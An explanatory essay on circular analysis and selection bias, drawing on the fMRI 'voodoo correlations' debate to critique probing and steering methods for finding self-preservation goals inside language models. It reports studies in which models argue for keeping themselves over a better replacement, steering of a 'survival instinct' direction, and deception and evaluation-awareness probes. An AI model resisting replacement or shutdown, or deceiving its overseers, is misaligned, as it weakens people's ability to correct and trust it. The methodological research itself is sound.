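# Circular analysis and selection bias in the search for goals inside AI models

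## How researchers look for a goal inside a model, and how selection misleads them

Circular analysis, also called double dipping, is the practice of using one set of data both to choose what to measure and to measure it. Someone who tries many measurements on noisy data and reports the strongest will usually overstate it, because noise partly determined which one came out strongest. Statisticians call this distortion selection bias. Brain imaging researchers argued publicly about it around 2009, when critics objected to correlations between brain activity and personality that researchers had picked from thousands of candidates. Research on AI language models now involves similar searches.

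Researchers look for goals inside models, especially a goal of staying in operation. Asking the model is a poor test because safety training may teach it to deny such motives without removing them, as Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. So some researchers examine the model's internal activity instead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this with an agent that had to reach a goal location, and recovered the agent's position, the goal's position and the next moves in the agent's plan. Positions are fairly easy to check because the experimenters know the right answer, but nobody has a known answer to check against when the question is whether a model treats its own shutdown as bad.

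### Reading and changing activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something and adds the result to the list. The list at any depth is therefore a running total of what the earlier layers contributed. The standard name for this total is the residual stream, which is also the term used in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The numbers in the list for one token at one layer are called activations.

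Suppose a researcher writes 400 prompts for a model that works as an office assistant. Half contain a notice that the operators will shut the model down tonight, and the other half contain a harmless notice, such as one about a new printer. The researcher runs every prompt through the model and saves the layer 14 activations at the last token. Each prompt is now a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and the researcher wants to know whether the shutdown points lie apart from the harmless ones.

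A linear probe handles this by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the products. A total above some threshold counts as "shutdown". The researcher finds the weights by fitting them to labelled examples. With thousands of weights and a few hundred prompts, some set of weights will separate those examples almost perfectly even if the labels are meaningless, so accuracy on them proves very little. Researchers therefore usually split the prompts, fitting the probe on training data, say 320 prompts, and scoring it on test data, the 80 prompts not used for fitting.

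A cruder tool needs only averages. Take the mean activation over the shutdown prompts, subtract the mean over the printer prompts, and the result is a difference-of-means direction:

d = mean(shutdown) − mean(printer)

A new prompt's score is how far it lies along this direction. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, which is why closely matched pairs are useful. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built their deception pairs from 306 true facts. Each fact appeared twice in identical words, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be deceptive. They used only the activations on the fact itself, because the label can be read from the instruction.

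Steering uses a direction to change the model instead of reading it. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this for seven behaviours, one of which they called survival instinct. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the survival-favouring answer was 0.35 without steering, 0.63 with the direction added and 0.28 with it subtracted. They looked for the best layer by testing every layer on the same held-out questions that supplied the scores, which is circular in form. This probably did little harm, because these figures come from layer 13, while the best layer for that model was usually 14 or 15, so the reported effect was usually not the largest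 one found.

The direction that best detects a concept inside a model is not necessarily the one that best steers the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared a continuous range of directions, from the plain difference of means to versions that correct for the spread within each class, and held the disturbance to unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing. The best layer can differ too. Bajwa and Poesio studied a model's awareness that a conversation has high stakes. They detected it best at layer 20 of 32 and steered it most strongly at layers 6 to 10.

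### What a result about shutdown could mean

With these tools a researcher might obtain a probe that sorts shutdown prompts from printer prompts with 95% accuracy and conclude that the model wants to survive. That conclusion runs together four claims:

- The model represents the idea of shutdown.
- The model distinguishes its own shutdown from another system's.
- The model represents its own shutdown as something to avoid.
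- That representation drives the model's behaviour.

The printer experiment tests only whether the model represents shutdown at all. A positive result is unsurprising, because a model that can answer questions about a shutdown notice must represent the notice's topic in some way. To find out whether the model distinguishes its own shutdown from another system's, the researcher needs prompts about both. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, used a balanced set of scenarios: shutdown of the responding model, shutdown of another process, cases without termination, and ordinary tasks. But the study's detector treats both kinds of shutdown as one class, so its accuracy measures only how well it detects shutdown in general.

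Avoidance is harder to show. A probe that separates "you will be shut down" from "the backup server will be shut down" may only be detecting the difference between second and third person. Better evidence would connect the model's own shutdown with other outcomes it avoids, using prompts that differ in both topic and grammar.

A model's outward behaviour also doesn't settle whether it has a goal. Migliarini and colleagues gave 23 models the same comparison between an installed system and a better-scoring replacement, casting the model as the installed system in one run and as the replacement in the other. They counted how often a model argued for keeping the installed system when cast as that system and for replacing it when cast as the replacement. The rate ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. This pattern could come from an internal aversion to replacement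 or from a habit of arguing for whatever role the prompt assigns, and the rates can't distinguish the two. Davaripour likewise cautions that a model's preference for keeping a process running does not demonstrate a motive.

A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects. In its final layers, probes could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the image patches that held objects, but transplanting those patches' activations from one image to another didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but the transplants did change the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a similar finding from language models, where researchers removed the information that a probe had found and saw that information can be easy to decode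 without being important to the task. So a claim about what drives behaviour needs an intervention, in which someone adds, removes or swaps activations and measures the result.

A self-preservation claim, in the strong sense, is the claim that a model internally represents its own continuation as something to protect and that this representation drives its behaviour.

### The best of 96 probes

If we keep the 400 prompts but assign the labels at random, half and half, the labels have nothing to do with the text. This makes the null hypothesis true by construction. A null hypothesis is the assumption that the claimed effect is absent, in this case that the activations carry no information about the labels.

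A probe then gets each test item right with probability one half. On 80 items, its accuracy has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80), or about 0.056, so scores of 0.45 and 0.55 are both ordinary. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. A single probe that gets 51 of the 80 items right (an accuracy of 0.64) has a p-value of about 0.01, which many journals would count as a finding.

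But the researcher rarely knows in advance where to look. Suppose there are 32 layers and three plausible token positions, which makes 96 probes. If their chance errors are independent, the luckiest of 96 will lie on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean:

0.5 + 2.5 × 0.056 ≈ 0.64

So the best probe should score near 0.64 even when there is nothing to find. The chance that at least one probe gets 51 or more right is roughly 60%, although the same score has a p-value of 0.01 for a probe chosen beforehand. The test set doesn't prevent this bias, because the researcher fitted every probe on training data alone but then used the test scores to choose which one to report.

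Real probes are not independent. Each layer adds to a running total, so neighbouring layers hold much the same numbers, and Panickssery and colleagues found that the directions from nearby layers resemble one another. Probes that resemble one another tend to make the same lucky guesses. For equally correlated scores, *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection* (2018) writes each one as a shared piece of luck plus a private piece, and with a correlation of ρ the private piece shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Only private luck can make one probe beat the others. The expected best score becomes

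0.5 + 2.5 × 0.056 × √(1 − ρ)

which is about 0.60 when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.54 when ρ is 0.9. The shared luck has not gone away, however. With an unusually kind test set, all 96 probes can look good together, and a larger test set is the cure for that.

The measured inflation varies widely. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and compared the peak accuracy with the accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data. The peak was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, made the same comparison for AI models of EEG, the electrical signal recorded from the scalp, and found an average gap of 0.034 and a largest gap of 0.191. Part of such a gap may be real, since a layer that suits one group of people can be worse for another. Still, in 9 of the 36 EEG comparisons, a middle layer's apparent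 advantage over the output became a disadvantage once the researchers stopped choosing the layer by its test score.

### Four errors with different remedies

Brain researchers faced this problem on a larger scale. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small boxes usually a few millimetres across, and repeatedly records a signal from each. A whole-brain scan contains tens of thousands of voxels. Researchers can look in each one, much as someone probing a language model can look at each layer and token position.

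A simulation on a teaching page of MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, shows that selection bias is distinct from the better-known problem of running many tests. The simulated brain had a region of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. The analysis selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, properly corrected for the number of tests, and found roughly the right region. In the same data, that region then appeared to respond more to A than to B, with a p-value below 0.01, although the true difference was zero. This happened because voxels where noise raised the response to A were more likely to be selected. The false difference disappeared when the region was defined using independent data.

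Correcting for the number of tests had protected the conclusion about whether an effect existed, but the estimate of its size was still distorted. The remedy for selection noise is fresh data. Davaripour, for instance, compared 160 candidate steering rules on training scenarios only, then scored the best one, unchanged, on other scenarios.

Testing many probes requires a stricter threshold than testing one. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, four or five of the 96 empty probes will pass. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so the best probe would need an accuracy of about 0.70 to pass. This correction is too strict for probes that overlap heavily. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) shows that when tests are equally correlated, the chance of any false alarm under this correction falls towards zero as the number of tests grows,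 which makes real effects needlessly hard to detect. Permutation tests, which reshuffle the labels and repeat the whole search, take the overlap into account.

Neither remedy removes a confound, which is another property that varies along with the one of interest. Fresh prompts from the same template will contain it too. If every shutdown notice is an urgent message from an administrator and every printer notice is a friendly one from a colleague, a probe that detects only urgency will separate the two very well on any number of test prompts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises this objection to probes that supposedly show whether a model recognises a test, because benchmark questions have a typical layout and the probes may respond to that. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, ran existing deception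 probes on honest texts with some of the surface features of deception. The probes often raised false alarms, for example on harmless sarcasm. The order of the answer options can matter too. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by whether the answer letter was A or B, whatever the behaviour. The remedy is to design prompts that break the link between the confound and the label.

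An accurate score can still mislead if it is compared with the wrong baseline. If 56 of the 80 test prompts are about printers, a rule that always answers "printer" scores 0.70, so a probe that scores 0.72 is barely better. Even with balanced classes, 0.5 may be too low a baseline. Barez and colleagues recommend subtracting the accuracy that the same kind of probe reaches on random labels, which shows how much accuracy can come from the probe's flexibility alone. In the EEG study, a researcher who compared the six models only with chance, which was 0.125 on an eight-way emotion task, would have concluded that all of them had useful representations. But Jeon and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to the signal strength in five frequency bands, and it beat all six models.

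## Brain–personality correlations chosen from thousands of voxels

Choosing the best of 96 probes is a small search by the standards of brain imaging. A researcher studying a personality trait may correlate it with activity in every voxel of a whole-brain scan, often with fewer than twenty subjects. In the 2000s, such comparisons produced some remarkably strong correlations. Vul and Pashler (2012), in *Voodoo and circularity errors*, recall a 2005 talk in which the speaker reported that activity in one small brain region accounted for most of the variation in how fast people walked out of the experiment several hours later. They found this far-fetched, and a few years later they and two colleagues tried to work out how such results arose.

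*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) first circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". It opens with examples of high correlations from well-known journals. In one study, 13 people played a game in which they were excluded, and their reported distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain. In another, people's proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with one region's response to angry speech.

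### Why 0.88 was a puzzle

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.96 therefore means that a single brain region accounts for 92% of the differences in anxiety.

Measurement error should make such values rare. Suppose each measurement X is a person's true value T plus an error E. The reliability of the measurement is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between people:

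reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Researchers usually estimate it by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results. Now take a brain measure A and a personality measure B whose errors have nothing to do with each other or with the true values. The errors don't help A and B to vary together, so the covariance, which is the top half of the correlation formula, stays the same. But they do spread out the measurements, which enlarges the standard deviations in the bottom half. Since the standard deviation of T equals the standard deviation of X times √reliability, the result is

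r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul and colleagues took their reliabilities from earlier research. Scales for the five main personality traits had reliabilities of 0.73 to 0.78, so assuming 0.8 was generous for the shorter questionnaires used in many of the imaging studies. Repeated brain scans were less reliable. The response of the amygdala to fearful faces, for example, had a reliability of 0.4 to 0.7 over two weeks. With reliabilities of 0.8 for personality and 0.7 for brain scans, even a perfect true correlation should give a measured correlation of √0.56, or about 0.75 (the paper gives 0.74).

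This limit applies to the expected value, and a single sample can exceed it by chance. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations"*, pointed out that with 25 people a sample correlation can easily differ from the true one by 0.4, so an observed 0.9 is compatible with a true 0.7. Vul and colleagues agreed in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009) that the only absolute limit on a sample correlation is 1. But chance should lower correlations as often as it raises them, so a literature full of correlations above 0.74 needs some other explanation.

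### How the high numbers arose

The published methods sections were often too brief to show how researchers had chosen their voxels, so Vul and colleagues asked them. They found 55 papers that reported 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a trait, and received details about 53 of the papers. In 28 of those, the researchers had correlated the trait with every voxel in the brain or in some region, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Some reported the average of the surviving voxels and others the best one. This procedure produced 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74.

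Vul and colleagues demonstrated the procedure by simulating 1,000 experiments with independent random numbers. Each experiment had 10 people, 10,000 voxels and one personality score per person. They then selected the voxels that correlated positively with the score at p < 0.01.

The size of the sample fixes how strong a correlation must be to pass. The test converts r into a statistic t:

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

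With n = 10 people, a one-sided p below 0.01 requires t above 2.90, which means a correlation r above about 0.72. Although the true correlation is zero everywhere, around 100 of the 10,000 voxels will pass by chance, and their correlations will average about 0.78. Averaging the voxels' signals before computing the correlation raises it further, because the selected voxels share a chance match with the trait, while the rest of their noise is independent and cancels out. With 100 independent voxels, the correlation exceeds 0.99. Real voxels overlap, so averaging their signals raises the correlation less.

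Researchers usually printed a scatterplot beside the correlation, with one dot per person. The plot can reveal that a single unusual person is responsible for the correlation, but it adds no evidence that the relationship is strong. Readers found it reassuring when the dots lay neatly along a line, but the threshold selected voxels whose dots would do so, even if the correlation came from noise.

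The same mechanism produces high correlations in data unrelated to brains. Vul and colleagues also correlated temperatures at a weather station in Alaska with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The correlations that passed a high threshold averaged −0.87, though the temperatures would be no use for predicting stocks. Vul and colleagues later learned that the psychologist Edward Cureton had described the same problem in 1950, in tests built by keeping the items that best predict some outcome. Cureton built such a test using random outcomes, checked it on the same data he had used to choose its items, and got a high validity score. He dismissed all validity scores obtained this way.

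### A difference between men and women that selection can create

Selection can also produce an apparent contrast between groups. Vul and colleagues discuss a study of jealousy by Takahashi and others, which correlated brain activity with how jealous men and women said they would feel about emotional infidelity. Two regions showed opposite patterns:

| Region | Correlation in men | Correlation in women |
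|---|---|---|
| Insula, chosen for its correlation in men | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Posterior superior temporal sulcus, chosen for its correlation in women | −0.07 | 0.88 |

The researchers picked the insula location because its correlation with jealousy in men was the strongest in its cluster. That guaranteed a high correlation for men, while the correlation for women could still fall near zero. In the other region, they picked the location by the correlation in women, so the pattern was reversed. Random data would also give a high correlation for the sex used to select each location and a low one for the other, so the contrast is not strong evidence that jealousy works differently in the two sexes, even though it was significant at p < 0.001.

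Men and women may still differ in this respect. To find out, a researcher would have to measure both on data not used to choose the region, or choose the region by a rule that treats men and women alike.

### Two remedies

Vul and colleagues proposed two ways to get an unbiased estimate. One is to choose the voxels without looking at the trait. In the study of social exclusion, the researchers could have found the part of each person's anterior cingulate that responded more to exclusion than to inclusion, and reduced its response to one number per person. Then they could have computed a single correlation between those numbers and the distress scores from the questionnaires. A few of the surveyed papers used this method. Its weakness is that the voxels that respond most to exclusion on average may not be those that differ most between sensitive and insensitive people.

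The other remedy is to split the data. If each person went through four scanner runs with exclusion and four without, researchers could use two of each to find the voxels that track distress, then compute the correlation from the other four runs. They could search the first half as extensively as they like. Each person's brain measure becomes noisier by a factor of √2, but the number of people stays the same and the final test needs no correction for the thousands of voxels searched.

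This split removes the scanner's noise but not the luck of who volunteered. Suppose that, among the 13 volunteers, those who are easily hurt happen to respond strongly in some voxel. Both halves of the scans will show the match because they come from the same people, although it may be absent in everyone else. Nichols later made this objection, and Vul and colleagues allowed in their reply that splitting the people, rather than each person's scans, might be necessary. *Is Political Ideology Correlated with Brain Structure?*, a preregistered study, gives an example of a split overturning a result. It searched half of its data and found that social ideology correlated with the size of the anterior cingulate, but the prediction, registered before the other half was analysed, failed in that half.

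### The critics' case

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that Vul and colleagues had misdescribed the method. In their account, researchers make only one inference, in which they test every voxel for a correlation with the trait, correct the threshold for the number of tests, and report where the correlation is reliably different from zero. The r they then report only describes a result the test has already established, so there is no second test for the selection to bias. Lieberman and colleagues said the survey could not have revealed this because it asked researchers how they had produced the numbers in their plots, not how they had reached their conclusions.

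Nichols and Poline added that the simulation, in which all the voxels are noise, was irrelevant to any paper with a properly corrected threshold. If a threshold allows a 5% chance of even one false voxel, then 95% of the time all the voxels that pass it reflect real effects. They compared brain imaging with genetics, where researchers routinely plot uncorrected results from hundreds of thousands of tests and expect readers to understand them.

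Lieberman and colleagues also disputed the scale of the problem. In their own simulation, samples of typical size rarely produced large correlations from noise alone. The surveyed studies had 18 people on average, compared with 10 in Vul's simulation. They also found that the correlations Vul and colleagues had classed as biased differed from those classed as sound by only about 0.12 on average.

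The statisticians Lindquist and Gelman (2009), in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, partly agreed with each camp. They found it compelling that most researchers had run a single valid test, but added that the correlation reported after such a test is still "radically inflated" and that readers will tend to take it at face value.

This seems right, and the critics' defence that the r values were only descriptive depends on nobody reading them as measures of strength. Vul and colleagues found that researchers had read them that way. In a 2005 paper, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute wrote that activity in one brain region accounted for 74% of the variance in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, against 16% for a questionnaire. They suggested that brain measures might explain far more of human behaviour than questionnaires could. The 74% came from selected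 voxels, whereas the 16% came from an ordinary correlation. Lieberman was a co-author of both this paper and the defence.

### How large was the bias?

The figure of 0.12 depends on the assumption that the sound correlations show what the biased ones would have been without selection. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (Yarkoni, 2009) gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and a researcher tests ten regions, chosen in advance and independently of the trait, in 20 people at p < 0.005. Only a correlation above 0.6 can reach significance, so any significant result will overstate the true correlation by at least half. In Yarkoni's simulation, the significant results averaged 0.69, and only 13% of the tests were significant. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the sound correlations in the survey were inflated too, and the gap between the two groups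 understates the total inflation.

Yarkoni concluded that small samples and strict thresholds inflated the correlations more than circular analysis did. With 20 people and the common threshold of p < 0.001, a true correlation of 0.3 that passes appears on average as 0.73. Vul and Pashler stress that correcting for multiple tests makes the surviving estimates worse, because a voxel needs more help from noise to pass a stricter threshold.

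The sample sizes behind the largest results fit this account. In response to the point about 18 people, Vul and colleagues wrote that the studies with correlations of 0.8 averaged only 12 people, and none had more than 16. Yarkoni describes a study of 14 people that found correlations ranging from −0.63 to −0.84 for a trait related to extraversion. A follow-up with 53 people found a correlation of −0.28 for the same relationship.

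The most direct way to measure the bias is to analyse the same data with and without circular selection. When Vul and colleagues wrote their reply, they knew of only one such reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford. A correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when they chose the voxels from some scanner runs and estimated the correlation from others, which reduced the variance explained from 66% to 31%. This single case can't be generalised, but the drop of about 0.25 is about twice the critics' 0.12. Vul and colleagues had urged researchers to reanalyse their stored data in the same way. Three years later, Vul and Pashler still knew of no other example, although they thought new papers with biased correlations had become rare.

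### What the two sides settled

Five researchers from different sides of the argument, including Vul and Nichols, answered the same fourteen questions for *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010). Kriegeskorte had published a warning about circular analysis in systems neuroscience the year before. The five agreed that correlations from selected voxels are not useful measures of how strong an effect is, that slight distortions were common in the field and severe errors less so, and that a claim about people in general requires selecting voxels in one group of people and estimating the effect in another.

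Nichols and Vul still disagreed about whether circular estimates should be published at all. Nichols would allow them if they were clearly labeled, for instance to check for outliers, whereas Vul thought they could only mislead. They also disagreed about how much the size of an effect matters. Nichols argued that researchers can't afford to run every experiment twice, so they must choose between finding where an effect is and measuring how large it is. Vul replied that almost any region will be related to almost any task to some tiny degree, so researchers learn little from knowing only that a correlation isn't zero.

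Whether the original effects existed had to be judged paper by paper, according to whether each had set its threshold properly. Vul and colleagues found that some hadn't. In their simulation, pure noise passed the social exclusion study's threshold in nearly every scan. But they also wrote that most of the literature was free of this particular mistake, and that many of the reported relationships were probably real but much weaker than they looked.

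Later work supports the idea that the true correlations were weak. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* (Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni, 2017), co-written by Wager, who had defended the field in 2009, compared two simulated scenarios, one with a few strong local correlations and one with weak correlations spread over much of the brain. Data from a large public brain-scanning project looked much more like the second. In that scenario, studies of 20 to 30 people mostly miss the effects and give a poor picture of the ones they find. *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* also found significant correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 between activity in regions of interest and measures of empathy and social understanding.

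### The same selection inside a model

A researcher looking for self-preservation in a language model can make the same error. Suppose she writes 12 scenarios in which a model faces shutdown, runs the model 50 times on each, and scores each scenario by how often the model tries to prevent the shutdown. She then takes 16,000 features, which are directions inside the model that an automated method has extracted as candidate concepts, and correlates each feature's average activation with this avoidance score across the 12 scenarios. The highest correlation is 0.89, and she reports that she has found the model's survival drive.

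The scenarios correspond to the people in the scanner, the avoidance score to the personality trait, and the features to the voxels. If none of the 16,000 features were related to avoidance and their chance errors were independent, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.89. Overlap between features lowers this figure, but a much smaller search is still risky. With 171 independent candidates, the number of emotion vectors that Anthropic's researchers extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest correlation would typically be 0.72.

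The same applies to neurons and layers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) looked for the layer of a language model where information about demographic identity had its effect, and chose the strongest of 32. It reports that average effects would have put the effect in the wrong place three times without a test that accounted for this choice and for related prompts. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, calls on statisticians to develop corrections for researchers who screen thousands of neurons. As in brain imaging, such corrections wouldn't make the selected neuron's correlation accurate.

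Which candidate wins is also uncertain. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) warns that a small set of neurons can predict a behaviour very well without being the only set that does, because many neurons carry overlapping information. The choice can also depend on unreported details. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) studies attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It repeated its own selection procedure on one model, as described in the paper, and recovered only three of the original ten heads.

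Both remedies also apply to AI models. The researcher can choose a feature by comparing shutdown notices with printer notices, without looking at the avoidance scores, and then compute one correlation. Or she can search freely on some scenarios and measure the best feature's correlation on others. Running the model another 50 times on the same 12 scenarios is not enough, just as rescanning the same 13 people isn't. More runs make each avoidance score more precise, but a feature that matches those 12 scenarios by chance will go on matching them. She needs a fair number of new scenarios, since a correlation over only 12 has a standard error of about 0.3 even when it is unbiased. Nichols's objection about cost is much weaker here, because writing another hundred prompts is far cheaper than scanning another hundred people.

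The problem with the jealousy study is especially relevant to claims about self-preservation. Suppose a researcher picks the feature that best tracks avoidance when the model faces shutdown, then finds that it doesn't track avoidance when another system faces shutdown. She may conclude that the feature is specific to the model's own survival. But she selected it using only the first set of scenarios, so a feature unrelated to avoidance in either set would show the same contrast if chosen this way.

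## Decoding a task from random numbers

Vul and colleagues proposed splitting the data as one of their remedies, but this protects a result only if the researcher splits the data before making any choice that depends on it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) shows what can happen when the split comes too late. Its example is the closest precedent in brain imaging for probing a language model, because it uses a classifier to read information from a pattern of activity.

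### High accuracy from noise

The data came from an fMRI experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects. In one task they judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, reflected the category of the object, the task, or both. Each combination of task and category was one condition. The analysis had four steps:

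1. Using all the scanner runs, they kept every voxel in the region whose response differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001, without correcting for the number of tests.
2. They split the runs, with odd runs as training data and even runs as test data.
3. In each half, they averaged the selected voxels' responses to each condition, which gave one pattern per condition.
4. They took two conditions at a time and gave each test pattern the label of the training pattern it correlated with more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

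Accuracy was above 90% for both category and task. Since the classifier was trained only on patterns from odd runs, a reader would probably conclude that the region carries a lot of information about both.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues then put numbers from a random generator through the same four steps and got equivalent results. Finally, they repeated the analysis with voxels chosen on data independent of the test data:

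| Data | What the classifier decoded | Voxels chosen with all runs | Voxels chosen independently of the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Object category | Above 90% | About 75% |
| Brain scans | Task | Above 90% | Chance |
| Random numbers | Category and task | Similarly high | Chance |

The 75% accuracy was still significant and agreed with an earlier study, so the region did carry information about category, though less than it had seemed. The evidence about the task disappeared. A reader could not have known from the original results which of the two findings to believe.

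### How selection gets past a later split

A short calculation shows how the test runs influenced the result. Take a voxel that contains only noise, and two conditions. Let D₁ be the difference between the conditions in the odd runs and D₂ the difference in the even runs, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The two are independent, so they have the same sign half the time. A test on all the runs combines them:

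z = (D₁ + D₂) / √2

The voxel passes at p < 0.001 if z is above 3.29 or below −3.29. The sum is rarely that far from zero unless D₁ and D₂ have the same sign. For normally distributed noise, the probability that they have opposite signs, given z, is exactly the two-sided p-value of z. The two halves therefore agree on the direction of the difference in at least 99.9% of voxels that pass. A classifier trained on the odd runs will do well on the even runs, although neither half contains any real difference.

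Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe selection as a crude form of training. Training a linear classifier gives every voxel a weight, and selection gives each one a weight of 0 or 1. They knew of no study in their field that had trained and tested a classifier on the same data, which everyone recognised as a mistake. But methods like the one in their example were widespread.

It is easy to make the same mistake with a probe. Suppose a researcher has 400 prompts with random labels and saves 4,096 activations from each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 numbers per prompt. She keeps the activations that differ between the two groups at p < 0.001 across all 400 prompts. About 131 will pass by chance. She then splits the prompts, fits a difference-of-means direction on 320 of them and tests it on the other 80. If the activations were independent, the expected accuracy would be about 97%. Real activations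 are substantially correlated, which would lower the accuracy. Searching fewer activations would also lower it. With a single layer of independent activations, about four would pass and the expected accuracy would be about 63%.

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured this effect in real brain data. They predicted three characteristics of young people from the connections between their brain regions, using the most promising 5% of connections. In one dataset of roughly 400 to 600 people, they compared choosing the connections on training data with choosing them on everyone:

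| Predicted characteristic | Correlation with true values, chosen on training data | Increase when chosen on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Matrix reasoning (a puzzle test) | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The leak inflated scores most where the true signal was weakest, and least in the largest of the four datasets, which had nearly 8,000 people. A search for a subtle motive using a few hundred prompts would therefore be especially vulnerable. The leak also changed the models' weights. Across the datasets and characteristics, their median correlation with the weights from the correct analysis was only 0.39 to 0.72. A researcher who used such weights to steer a language model would have a worse steering direction as well as an inflated score.

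### A hundred points in a hundred dimensions

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also explain why a linear classifier can separate its training examples even when the labels are meaningless. They give the case of 100 response patterns from a region of 100 voxels. A linear classifier has one weight per voxel plus a threshold, so it has 101 adjustable numbers. To separate the patterns perfectly, it is enough to satisfy one equation for each pattern xᵢ:

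w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

Here w is the list of weights, b sets the threshold, and yᵢ is 1 for one label and −1 for the other. That makes 100 equations with 101 unknowns, which have a solution whatever the labels are, unless the patterns line up in some special way, such as three on one line. The same thing happens in fewer dimensions. A threshold can separate any two points on a line, and a straight line can split any three points in a plane by label, however they are labelled, as long as the three aren't on one line.

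Randomly labelled points usually remain linearly separable until there are about twice as many points as dimensions. This follows from Wendel's theorem, which *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) applies to this problem. For a probe on 4,096 activations, the threshold is roughly 8,000 prompts. Someone with 320 training prompts should expect any sufficiently flexible linear probe to separate them perfectly, even if their labels are random, so perfect separation doesn't show whether the model represents shutdown.

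The same goes for plots that show the training prompts as dots along a probe's direction, with the two classes in separate clouds. These plots should show held-out prompts instead.

Separability also leaves a logistic probe, a common type of linear probe, with no best set of weights, as *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses. Once the probe separates its training data perfectly, making all its weights larger always improves the fit. The usual fix is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. But someone has to choose the strength of the penalty, which adds another setting through which information about the test data can leak.

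### Comparisons that only look independent

Using the same data for selection and testing can produce false positives even when the researcher selects on one comparison and tests another. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this with simulated scans like those described earlier. They selected voxels by the difference A − D and then tested A − B, whose true value was zero. In 100 simulations, the test was significant at the 0.05 level 20 times and at the 0.01 level 9 times. A valid test would give about 5 and 1.

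The problem is fairly obvious here because A appears in both comparisons. Selecting by A + B and testing A − B looks safer. The weights in these comparisons are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and statisticians call them orthogonal because multiplying them pairwise and adding the products gives zero. But orthogonal weights don't guarantee independent results. If A and B are averages over n_A and n_B independent measurements, each with noise variance σ², then

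cov(A + B, A − B) = var(A) − var(B) = σ² × (1/n_A − 1/n_B)

The correlation between A + B and A − B is zero only if the two conditions have equal numbers of measurements. With 300 prompts for A and 100 for B, the average for B is noisier, so the features with the highest A + B tend to be those where noise raised B. The correlation is then −0.5, and among pure-noise features in the top 1% for A + B, A − B averages about 1.3 standard errors below zero.

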